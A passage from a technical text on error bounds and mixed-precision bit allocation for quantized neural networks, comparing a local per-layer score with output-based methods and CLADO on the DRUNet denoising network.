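The first term carries earlier errors forward, and the second is the new local error. A worst-case bound multiplies the earlier error by $\|W_i\|$. Houache and colleagues use the factor by which $W_i$ enlarges the error on each input, which is never larger than $\|W_i\|$ and may be much smaller. A per-input factor exists even for dot-product attention, a component of language models that has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

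They use the mean and standard deviation of the resulting errors to derive a bound that holds with a chosen probability. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations with probability at most $p$. For $p = 1\%$, this is about 10 standard deviations. The theorem requires the true mean and variance of the errors on the inputs the network will receive. Estimates from a calibration sample may differ from these, so the bound calculated in practice is not a strict guarantee.

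A second version of the bound tracks the error layer by layer and adds up the probabilities of failure. A sequential network with 64 layers has 127 possible failures. If each is allowed an equal share of a total failure probability of 5%, each layer's bound must allow for about 50 standard deviations, so probabilistic bounds can also become conservative with depth.

Beuzeville and colleagues apply a similar idea to rounding errors in arithmetic. In the worst case, $k$ operations with a relative error of at most $u$ each produce a total relative error of about $ku$. If each error averages zero regardless of the earlier errors, the total is at most about $\lambda\sqrt{k}\,u$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. For 1,000 operations and $\lambda = 3$, this lowers the bound from $1{,}000u$ to about $95u$, which holds with a probability of about 98%.

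#### A score that ignores the later layers

Houache and colleagues allocate bits using only the local error. They run each calibration image through the exact network once and calculate how much each layer's output would change if that layer were rounded to each candidate number of bits. The score of a group of layers is the mean of this change plus about 4.5 standard deviations. The method starts with the highest precision everywhere and repeatedly lowers the precision of the group whose score rises least per bit saved, until the network fits the memory limit. This is equivalent to treating every $L_i$ in the layer-replacement bound as equal.

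The main test used DRUNet, an image-denoising network with 32.64 million weights in 64 convolutional layers, which form 36 groups. Six candidate precisions for each group would give about $10^{28}$ combinations. The table shows each result's peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. The unrounded network reaches 34.66, and rounding every weight to 4 bits gives 28.98.

| Average bits allowed | Local score | Output error, one group at a time | CLADO |
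|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 33.30 | 31.96 | 34.10 |
| 4 | 34.40 | 34.25 | 34.41 |
| 4.5 | 34.51 | 34.45 | 34.50 |
| 5 | 34.57 | 34.46 | 34.58 |

The method in the third column rounds one group at a time and measures the effect on the final output, so the measurement includes the influence of the later layers. CLADO also measures how the errors of pairs of layers interact. CLADO performs almost the same as the local score at 4 bits or more and clearly better at 3.5 bits. In a timing test with the same candidate precisions for both, CLADO took over six hours on two graphics cards to choose the bits, while the local score took 9 seconds on one.

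The local score does better than measuring the output directly, but this does not show that later amplification is unimportant. The output-based method expresses error in decibels, and removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error, which adds about 6 decibels for every group regardless of its sensitivity. A rule based on the increase in decibels per bit saved will therefore mostly pick the largest groups. A fairer test would use the output error itself.

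Houache and colleagues also set half of the pixels in the calibration images to zero, while keeping the test images intact. At an average of 4 bits, the local score still reached 34.43, but CLADO fell to 27.82. This is worse than giving every layer 4 bits, which needs no measurements and reached 28.98. With a different kind of damage that removed 90% of the values, CLADO reached 28.93.

#### When the output error needs a guarantee

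The measurements lead to good allocations in these tests, but they guarantee nothing about a new input. The worst-case bounds also hold for new inputs, but they are too loose to be useful for the large networks above. It is unclear how well these bounds would allocate bits, because Houache and colleagues did not test an allocation based on worst-case constants.

Dividing the budget by measured constants and checking it against provable ones still gives a higher cost than the measurements alone would suggest. In the two-layer polynomial example, suppose the measurements correctly suggest equal constants, while the provable values are 100 and 1. Equal budgets $e$ then have to satisfy $100e + e \le 0.01$, which gives a cost of about 20,200. Using the provable constants for the division as well lowers the cost to 12,100, the minimum for any division that satisfies the provable bound. Reducing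 it further requires a tighter provable constant for the first layer.
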